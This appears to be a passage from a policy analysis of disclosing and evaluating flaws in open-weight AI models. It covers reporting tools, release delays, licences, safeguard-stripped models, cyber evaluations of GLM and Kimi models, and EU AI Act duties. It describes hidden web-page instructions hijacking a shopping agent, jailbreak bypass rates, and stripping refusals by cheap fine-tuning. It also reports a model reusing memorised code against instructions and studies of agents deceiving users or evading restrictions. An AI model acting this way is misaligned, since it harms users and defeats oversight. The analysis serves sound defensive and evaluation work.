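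FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one form to many places. Suppose a tester discovers that Larch 2 obeys instructions hidden in suppliers' web pages when it shops for the recipe site. The tester would start the form by answering three yes-or-no questions.

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? The tester answers no, because the almond order was only a test.
2. Could somebody with bad intent use it? The tester answers yes, and the form adds questions about malicious use.
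3. Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, real or synthetic? The tester answers no. A yes would end the normal process and direct the tester to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

The tester then describes the flaw in a form with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The tool suggests which of the developer's policies the behaviour may violate and where to send the report, then produces a file that other organisations' software can process. The tester can either download the file and handle the report privately, in which case the service stores nothing, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases.

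Once the tester names Larch 2 as the affected model, the tool automatically adds its developer to the list of recipients, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The tester should check that list before sending the report, because some databases exist to inform the public. If one of them published the report on the first day, the embargo would end before the developer had read it.

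Most of the people who run Larch 2 won't be on the list. Longpre and colleagues don't cover flaws that pass from one model to another through further training, which they leave to future work. The tester therefore still has to look for the publishers of modified versions, the smaller inference providers and the deployers, which is a large part of the work for open-weight models.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination. Longpre and colleagues leave all three questions for later research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. The participants pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team then fixed. This is decent evidence that people can complete the form, but not of what recipients will do with the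 reports.

The consultation behind the tool involved 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of them worked for companies classed as AI developers, none of which was Chinese. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly consulted North Americans and Europeans. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so a reporting network without them would miss many of the developers it most needs to reach.

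### Which developers have an address

Meta's use policy for Llama 3.1 lists four ways to report a problem: a GitHub page for problems with the model, a web form for risky outputs, Meta's programme for security bugs, and an email address for violations of the policy. A tester who finds that Llama gives weapons advice to anyone claiming to be a researcher could reasonably pick any of the first three, including the GitHub page, which is public. Longpre and colleagues note that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers.

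The Chinese developers' model cards give less guidance on reporting flaws. DeepSeek's card for R1 and Moonshot's for Kimi K2, both from 2025, gave a general email address for questions. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 describes in detail how the company ran its benchmarks but includes no safety test results and no contact for reporting flaws.

Z.ai launched a disclosure site in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the site covers more than 2,400 flaws that GLM models have found in other people's software, including the Linux kernel. A company that reports so many flaws to others presumably understands why a maker needs a private inbox for such reports, and Z.ai could easily open one for flaws in GLM itself.

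When a developer has no inbox for reports, the tester can post on the model's Hugging Face page, where anyone can read the message, or ask a coordinator such as CERT to contact the developer. CERT normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not the developer has a fix, so the tester doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a reply.

### What a developer can do

A developer can do the most about a finding before it publishes the weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese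 lab had previously said publicly that it was delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

The delay seems to have lasted eleven days. noze dates the weights to 25 August, three days before the deadline, and counted 94,403 downloads by 2 September, so the Artifacts Hub's date of 4 September is too late. Hugging Face's record shows that the model's page was created on 25 August and last changed on 4 September, so the Hub may have used the date of the last change.

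It isn't clear what changed in those eleven days. The model card lists the same scores Z.ai had announced on 14 August: 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai may have strengthened only the filters around its own service, retrained the model's refusals in a way that didn't affect these tests, or never rerun them. A short account of what the partners found and what Z.ai did about it would have cleared this up and helped other developers judge whether a delay of this length is worth copying.

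Even a well-used delay has limits. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The trusted-access programme has the same weakness. If the model on Hugging Face has the sensitive abilities, anyone who downloads it can use them without Z.ai's approval. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

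An outside report can change the model for everyone only during a delay before release. A tester who finds a flaw through early access should therefore tell the developer at once, even if the evidence is incomplete. A month later, the same finding may need a better experiment, but it can no longer stop the release.

Some developers may learn little from their own tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights. They examined 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. This suggests that for many models an outsider's report could be the first serious evidence of how the weights behave once people modify them. A model that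 fails the criteria isn't necessarily dangerous, since a small model may pose little risk however badly its developer tested it.

After release, the developer can correct the documentation, announce the flaw and offer a new version, though some deployers will never install it. It can also use the report when training its next model, but how much the report helps depends on the kind of finding. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. On training data, they cite studies in which developers removed whole scientific subjects, which left the models without dangerous knowledge and made it harder to train that knowledge into them later. Removing toxic text, or text about refusing requests, had no such lasting effect.

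A report that Larch 2 explains how to grow a pathogen is therefore useful to the people choosing data for the next base model. A report that it insults people probably won't help them, and the developer would do better to address that in post-training, even though others can undo the work. Filtering the training data doesn't always work either. One team's filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model but removed many harmless documents, and an attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering also has to wait for a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base, so a report about GLM-5.2 in June could not have changed what GLM-5.3 learned from its original training data.

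### Inference providers and licence terms

An inference provider can filter requests, check who its customers are, and search its logs for signs that someone has used the flaw. Those logs may be the best available evidence of whether attackers already know about it. If two of four large providers find the attack in last month's traffic, the tester has a strong reason to shorten the embargo.

A developer can use its licence to influence what providers do. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause that Z.ai added for GLM-5.3. It requires a company that sells access to models to pass Z.ai's security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides, within reason, what the review covers. According to noze, the rest of the text follows the permissive MIT licence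 almost word for word.

The clause applies to the biggest cloud companies and hardly anyone else. It doesn't cover a smaller provider with thousands of customers, or a company that builds the model into a specific feature of its own product. According to noze, it also exempts companies that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. A large cloud company could therefore offer GLM-5.3 through a small partner that runs the model, and neither would need a review. Brand and Lambert add that the licence doesn't define "affiliates", which leaves some companies unsure whether they are over the limit.

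The clause also doesn't cover most downloads. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, has the ordinary MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the main model.

The clause is also poorly timed for handling flaws, because it requires a check before the provider starts and most findings arrive later. Neither noze's account nor Brand and Lambert's describes any duty for a provider to report a flaw, pass on a warning or install a corrected version. A more useful term might require any provider above a modest size to register a security contact and answer warnings within a week. Moonshot is better placed to do this because the Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell inference or fine-tuning to make a commercial agreement with it, which should at least give it a contact at each company.

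Brand and Lambert worry that custom licences deter people when many other models are available. A provider that dislikes a notification duty can offer a different model. Such a duty would work better if several leading developers adopted the same one.

### Hosts, modified versions and deployers

A host can label, restrict or remove a model, and it can also help to find the people who have published modified versions. GLM-5.3's page listed 37 compressed versions and three that people had trained further, and Hugging Face could message the publishers of all 40. Reaching these publishers matters because many users never use the original model. By 2 September, compressed versions from the company Unsloth alone had 74,544 downloads.

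The list has gaps because it relies largely on uploaders to name the model they started from. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards and wants to avoid attention can leave the name out. Casper and colleagues list model tracing among their open problems, and better methods would help with both warnings and abuse investigations. If a host could recognise a descendant of Larch 2 from its weights, it could put a warning on that model's page without the uploader's help.

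Deployers can often act fastest. The recipe site's operators can start requiring approval for large orders as soon as they learn of the flaw and the kind of damage it could do. They can then test their own instructions against the flaw, which nobody else can do properly, and switch to another model if the results are bad.

This suggests sending different people different amounts of detail at different times. Suppose the developer's own service handles 30% of Larch 2's use, four inference providers handle another 50%, and hundreds of other deployments share the rest. Privately notifying the developer and the four providers would cover 80% of use with little risk of a leak. The tester can't reach the other deployments privately, so those need a public warning. These figures and the dates below are only illustrative.

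| Day | Who hears | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and a coordinator | Full reproduction instructions | Confirm the flaw and check related models |
| 7 | The four inference providers and the host | The attack texts and a description | Add filters, search logs, find modified versions |
| 30 | The public | Summary results and advice, without the attack texts | Limit what the agent can buy, test a replacement |
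| 90 | The public | Everything | Check the finding and any fix |

The week between the first two rows gives the developer time to say that the tester has made a mistake. If a provider's logs show that attackers are already using the flaw, the public warning should go out immediately.

Other findings need a different plan. If the flaw is dangerous medical advice, the tester can warn the public within days of telling the developer. If the model gives real help with a weapon, the people to tell include developers of similar closed models and organizations that have never used the model, such as a government testing institute or companies that could screen orders for the materials. In the weapons case, the public may never need the information in the last row of the table.

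### The dispute over safeguard-stripped models

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism called for public repositories to prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed. The group also wants developers to make safeguards harder to remove before they release their models, and governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks, CBS News reports. It isn't asking for an end to open-weight releases or a slowdown in AI development.

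Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, replied that the company regularly acts against models that break its content policy. But he said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He argued that a model stripped of its refusals isn't necessarily harmful, because refusals can also block legitimate work. He cited Hugging Face's use of Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July break-in.

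The example supports part of his argument, because it shows that refusals can hinder a defender during an emergency and that having another model to turn to is valuable. But CBS News doesn't say that the models Hugging Face used had been stripped of their safeguards, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Baptista and Chen name as one of them, is an ordinary release. If a model with its safeguards intact was good enough, the case doesn't show that defenders need stripped ones. A stronger example would be an investigator whose open-weight model also refused and who could finish the work only with a modified copy, which has probably happened somewhere.

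In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, one stripped model, built from an Alibaba model and running on a laptop, compiled answers to requests about a toxin and explosives, but the group found almost no evidence of terrorists using the models it tested. A ban would also affect everyone who uses a stripped model to write violent fiction, study propaganda or test a security system.

Safeguards are easy to remove, which weakens both the case for a ban and the claim that research depends on Hugging Face hosting stripped copies. According to the group, free tools can strip a small model in minutes, so a determined attacker or a researcher could make their own copy. The remaining disagreement is about people who can download a file but can't or won't modify one. They include careless teenagers, impulsive attackers and hobbyists with harmless projects, and nobody has counted any of these groups.

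The ban would make more difference for very large models. Modifying a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes expensive machines and some expertise, so a person who uploads a stripped copy saves others that effort. But most people would need rented machines or an inference provider to run the copy, so providers could stop many of them by refusing to serve stripped versions of the largest models, even if Hugging Face changed nothing.

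Enforcement would be awkward. If a host searched for words such as "uncensored", uploaders would stop using them, so the host would have to test the models. If Hadley's figure of $500 for the benchmark is the price for one model, testing the 29,000 or so repositories that now advertise uncensored models would cost $14.5 million. If the $500 covered all 162 models in the October run, the total would be about $90,000. A host could probably use a much shorter test, since a few dozen questions would reveal a gap as wide as the one between Llama 3.1 8B and its stripped version.

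A host would learn from the test that a model rarely refuses, but not what the model is for, which is what Jernite and Hadley disagree about. The host could label a low-scoring model, leave it out of search results and ask people to apply before they download it, and remove models whose publishers promote them for violence. This would delay researchers a little and put at least one obstacle in front of an impulsive user, though someone who had been approved could still post the file elsewhere. For the most capable models, this seems a better first step than a general ban or no change, and a host could measure its effect by comparing downloads before and after.

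### What a day's notice could achieve

On 8 October, Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named and invited comments. CBS News published its report within about a day. That is extremely short notice by the standards of coordinated disclosure, but whether the short notice did any harm depends on what the companies could have done with more time.

A longer embargo would have achieved almost nothing for the stripped models, because no developer could repair them and anyone could already find them. Hugging Face could have removed particular repositories within a day if the group had named them, but it would have needed months to review thousands and might have needed even longer to decide whether to change its policy.

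More time could have helped with the ordinary models. The developer of a closed model that had answered a self-declared terrorist in full could have added a filter within a week or two, and the group could have retested the model before publishing. Inference providers could have done something similar for the open-weight models they serve. Readers would then have learned which companies responded to a private warning, and buyers could have considered this alongside a model's score.

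A day is also too short for a developer to find mistakes in its score. To check the score, the developer has to work out which version the group tested and with what settings, rerun the questions, and read the replies. With two weeks, a company might have caught a problem like the summer pilot's mismatched settings before the ranking appeared. It might also have caught a wrong grade, which under the October rules could by itself decide whether a model failed.

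Companies could correct a model's name, prepare a statement and tell their safety staff within a day. Meta and Hugging Face both replied to CBS News. Alibaba and the maker of Falcon3 had not yet replied. It would have been easier to interpret this as a decision not to answer if they had been given two weeks.

Two weeks' notice before publication would have been a reasonable compromise. Developers would have had time to rerun a few hundred questions and add a filter, but no company would have had time to suppress the results. The group could have sent each developer the full replies from that developer's models, told Hugging Face which repositories it had tested, and still published only the summary.

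## How far can findings from governments and rival developers be trusted?

The developer of an open-weight model can't choose who tests it, although it can check a tester's figures if it gets two weeks' notice. Some of the most detailed studies of Chinese open-weight models come from the US government, which wants other countries to use American AI, and from Anthropic, which sells a competing product.

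### Testing without permission

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated it. Anyone who downloads a model can test it, and the developer can't choose the questions, cut the test short or delay the results.

A rival developer can also pick the tests on which its own product does best, keep trying attacks until one works, and publish when the result will get the most attention. The developer of an open-weight model can't run all the same tests on a closed rival. Anthropic can alter GLM-5.3's weights and report what the altered model does, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that to Claude. Open-weight models therefore face some attacks that outside testers can't try on closed ones, and readers who compare the results may mistake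 a difference in testing for a difference in safety.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry. In September 2025, CAISI (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

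CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Buyers may well want to know this, but CAISI ran no matching test for American government narratives, so its choice of test favoured the American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has no test of that kind, and it describes its methods in much more detail. CAISI took several steps that an evaluator trying to make GLM-5.2 look bad could have skipped. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. On mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

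The main cyber test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for 16 steps between crashing the program and running an attacker's code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the three closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure ability, and switched them back on to measure refusals.

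In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Security staff make similar requests in their work, so whether a model should refuse them is partly a matter of policy. In the biology test, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't grade those answers for accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer would also have counted against the model.

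In tests of prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, none of the 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model probably more robust than other open-weight models. This is among the more believable findings in the assessment, because it is favorable to a Chinese company and CAISI had no obvious reason to invent it.

CAISI kept four of its benchmarks private: one for software engineering, one for hijacking and two for refusals. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on the private software test, compared with 12 points below on a well-known public one. CAISI takes the private result as evidence against Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lies between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI may be right, because the public test has been available to train on for years. But outsiders can't check whether the private tasks were fair, and the two tests measure different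 skills.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

NIST published the British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 while only Moonshot could run the model. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not get as far as running an attacker's code on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

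In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

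The institutes called the results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Politicians were less careful. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, posted that the United States was still ahead and praised its innovators. That week, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Washington and Beijing were arguing over whose models other countries should use. Xi Jinping had just told an audience in Shanghai that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country".

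The size of the American lead over Kimi K3 depends heavily on which American models are compared. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives an average ExploitBench score of 76.2% for the top American models, 44 points above Kimi K3. Mythos Preview's 57.2% in the earlier assessment is only 25 points above Kimi K3. Someone could therefore quote the larger gap to reassure Congress or the smaller one to alarm it, without misreporting a number.

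### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, drew much more attention. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading American systems. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They argued that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards against misuse. They also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model.

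According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the uncertainty in that difference would be

standard error = √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

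Based on an approximate 95% interval, Mythos Preview could be up to six percentage points better than GLM-5.3 on this test, or up to three points worse.

The attempts probably weren't independent. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts presumably means ten runs at each. A model that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again, and 50 successes could come from five tasks solved every time or from most of the tasks solved about once. The second pattern would be much better evidence about other vulnerabilities. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by

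1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike the runs on one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the 410 attempts would be worth about 111 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly −7 to +10 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would remove some of this uncertainty. That requires the results for each task.

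On this evidence, it is fair to call the two models "comparable", but the data are too thin to show that they are equal or that Mythos Preview is still ahead.

Anthropic's second benchmark, which it built itself, is even less reliable for measuring small differences. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Even a gap of four successes to none could be luck, since if two equally good models had four successes between them, all four would come from the same model about 12% of the time.

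Anthropic also had researchers work alongside the model. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned known flaws into an exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, at a cost of $20.40. These sessions are good evidence of what an expert can do with these models but poor evidence of what a novice could do, because an expert decided what to ask for and the price doesn't include that expertise.

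### Bypass rates and modified models

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that the range covers three conditions. Two techniques used on the released model worked 64% and 92% of the time, while the 100% came from a copy that Anthropic had modified to weaken its refusals.

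The study was right to include the modified copy, since anyone can make one. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to make its copy, which refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three public benchmarks and kept nearly all of the original model's ability.

The 64% and 92% figures describe the model Z.ai released, but the 100% figure describes a model that Anthropic made, so presenting all three as one range can mislead readers. Z.ai could lower the first two figures in its next release by training the model better, but it would find the 100% much harder to reduce, as would any other open-weight developer. Tom's Hardware notes that, when asked directly, the released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did.

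The comparison with Claude is also between different kinds of product. Claude's customers use a service with filters around the model. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had built protections for GLM-5.3 too, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. An attacker with a private copy can leave those systems out, so testing the bare model is right for that threat. A company choosing between two online services needs a test of both with their filters running.

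CAISI tested the downloaded weights and warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in finding that open weights spread dangerous abilities. It sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing, and campaigns for regulation, as Tom's Hardware points out.

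It is harder to tell which way that interest would bias the results. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a step change and gave it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. When Anthropic reports that a downloadable model has nearly caught up, it supports that warning but also tells customers that they can get something similar from a competitor for much less. American officials could likewise use a low score for a Chinese model as evidence that America is winning, or a high score as evidence that China is dangerous, so a critic could call either result biased.

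The choice of comparison is easier to criticise. Mythos Preview dated from April, and by September it was no longer the strongest American model on this kind of task. Axios reported that, in Z.ai's own tests at the time of its announcement, GLM-5.3 scored below Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. Anthropic's choice was sensible in one respect, because it had restricted Mythos Preview and wanted to know when other models would match it. But a headline about "Mythos-class" hacking leaves out that stronger American models already existed.

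Z.ai did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about a later study of GLM-5.3. It had little reason to dispute the capability results, since it had advertised similar ones. The damaging claim was that its safeguards are weak, and a useful reply would have included an independently measured bypass rate for its own service.

### What other evaluators found

The cybersecurity company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its best result so far for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment,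 though the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

Irregular isn't entirely independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its evaluations of their own models. But it reported that GLM-5.3's success in finding vulnerabilities planted in open-source code was weaker evidence of its ability than it seemed, because the model had often seen the original code during training. Code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory.

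GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and got correct answers that way. A tester who graded only the answers would have overrated the model's skill at finding flaws and missed that it had broken an instruction.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench, and its results show how misleading a single score can be. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The testers found in the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. They changed three settings that affected how the model's earlier reasoning carried over to later turns, and the average rose to 8.34.

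The settings changed the score nearly fourteenfold, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone. The institute caught the problem because a new model had done worse than the old one, which looked wrong. An evaluator who expected or hoped for a low score might not have checked the logs. The institute reran GLM-5.2 with the new settings but kept its earlier figure of 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, so its comparison between GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 is less reliable than its comparison between the two GLM models.

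After that correction, the evaluators' scores agree fairly well. The table converts them all to percentages of the available credit.

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How it counted attempts on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One per task |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One per task |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | Best of three |
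| British and American institutes | 24% | Not tested | |
| Z.ai | Not reported | 54.4% | Three, combined |

After the Japanese institute revised its settings, three assessments of GLM-5.2 fell within three percentage points of one another. The American government's CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score than its Chinese developer, Z.ai, did. CAISI's figure is high partly because it kept the best of three attempts at each task. Z.ai's test notes, quoted by noze, describe a generous method too, giving credit for anything the model achieved in any of three runs. The remaining difference may come from the software around the model. The Japanese institute couldn't say which of its three changes had mattered most.

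Open weights made this agreement possible. Each institute could run the model without asking Z.ai, and the testers could run the same model again when the first Japanese result looked odd. But the agreement is narrower than it looks in the table, because everyone used the same benchmark. If GLM-5.3 had learned about those 41 public vulnerabilities during training, all the scores would be too high. The Japanese institute raised this possibility itself, and also pointed out that a real browser has defences the test leaves out.

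Evaluators using other tests agree less. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, which fits Anthropic's finding that it came close to a model from April. Lee and Barry estimated six to seven months. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's attack results to a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released eight months earlier. All of them place GLM-5.3 behind the American frontier and ahead of earlier open-weight models, but none has published enough evidence to support a policy that depends on whether the gap is four months or eight.

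### Counting studies of misbehaviour

In September 2026 Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. The problem is probably not confined to one model or laboratory, but a count of studies can't establish that Chinese models misbehave more often than American ones.

Open-weight models are likely to be the subject of more worrying studies than closed ones, even if they are equally deceptive, because anyone can test them. If researchers run 200 studies of open-weight models and 50 of closed ones, and 10% of each find an agent deceiving its user, they will publish 20 worrying studies of open-weight models and five of closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese models are likely to be overrepresented in these findings. Studies that find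 nothing are also less likely to be published.

The Straits Times qualifies its report by noting that Reuters found no evidence that the agents powered by Chinese models had escaped their operators' control on their own, as some agents at American companies had. This could mean that they are better behaved, less capable or less closely watched. Private operators of open-weight models have no duty to tell Reuters what their agents do.

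### What an outsider needs to check a claim

The Japanese institute's missing submissions suggest that a publisher should start by releasing the exact model file and its precision, the software that connected the model to the test, and every setting, including what happened to the model's earlier reasoning. The publisher should also report how many runs ended without an answer.

The publisher should also release the result for each task. For Anthropic's comparison, this would be a table with 41 rows and two columns, each cell holding a number from 0 to 10. A reader could then work out how much the successes cluster and replace the invented ρ above with one estimated from the data. If the task names seem sensitive, the publisher could use letters instead.

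Testers should report the bypass rate for each condition separately, give the number of attempts, and say whether they used the released weights, a modified copy or the developer's service. They can keep attack prompts private if a second evaluator with different interests reruns a random sample of them. For a study by an American company, the evaluator might be a university in a country that makes no leading models, or a Chinese laboratory that both sides accept, if one exists.

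Readers also need to know who funded the work, what the publisher sells, and when it chose the comparison models. If Anthropic had announced in August that it would test GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview and its newest model, nobody could suspect it of choosing them after seeing the scores. The publisher should print the reply from the tested model's developer beside the findings, or say that the developer had, for example, two weeks to reply and didn't.

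Outsiders would still be unable to repeat the tests of the American models. They can download GLM-5.2 and rerun CAISI's public tests on it, but they can't get Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off, as CAISI did. CAISI would have needed the American companies' cooperation to get those versions. If the companies gave another country's institute the same access for a week, it could check the American models' results as well.

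## What does the law require, allow and forbid?

Even carefully gathered evidence has to be legal to collect and publish. Recent AI laws mostly require developers to document and report certain things, and barely cover outsiders who test their models. Outsiders have to worry more about contracts, hacking law and copyright, which all predate language models. Some material is illegal for almost anyone, including researchers, to keep or pass on.

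### Which EU duties open models escape

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Provider" here does not mean an inference provider.

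A developer doesn't avoid these duties by giving the model away. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts free supply as making a model available on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and the FAQ counts downloads as a form of supply. A Chinese company that posts weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download is therefore probably a provider under the Act.

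The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for model providers. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities, explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

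To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. According to the FAQ, the developer also can't monetise it. GLM-5.3-Flash probably qualifies because it has an ordinary MIT licence. GLM-5.3 is more doubtful because the largest cloud companies must pass Z.ai's security review before using it commercially. Kimi K3 seems even less likely to qualify because companies that sell access to it need a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions authoritatively.

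The exemption makes outside testing more important, because a company that builds a recipe site on an exempt open model may have to rely on what outsiders have published about the model's limitations. If it used a closed model, it would be entitled to an account of them.

### Why systemic risk removes the exemption

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act's definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on those models. According to Recital 104 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an open licence does not justify exempting such a model. Publishing weights gives outsiders some of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to provide, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

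The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

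Outsiders can often estimate which side of the threshold a model falls on:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at once × training tokens

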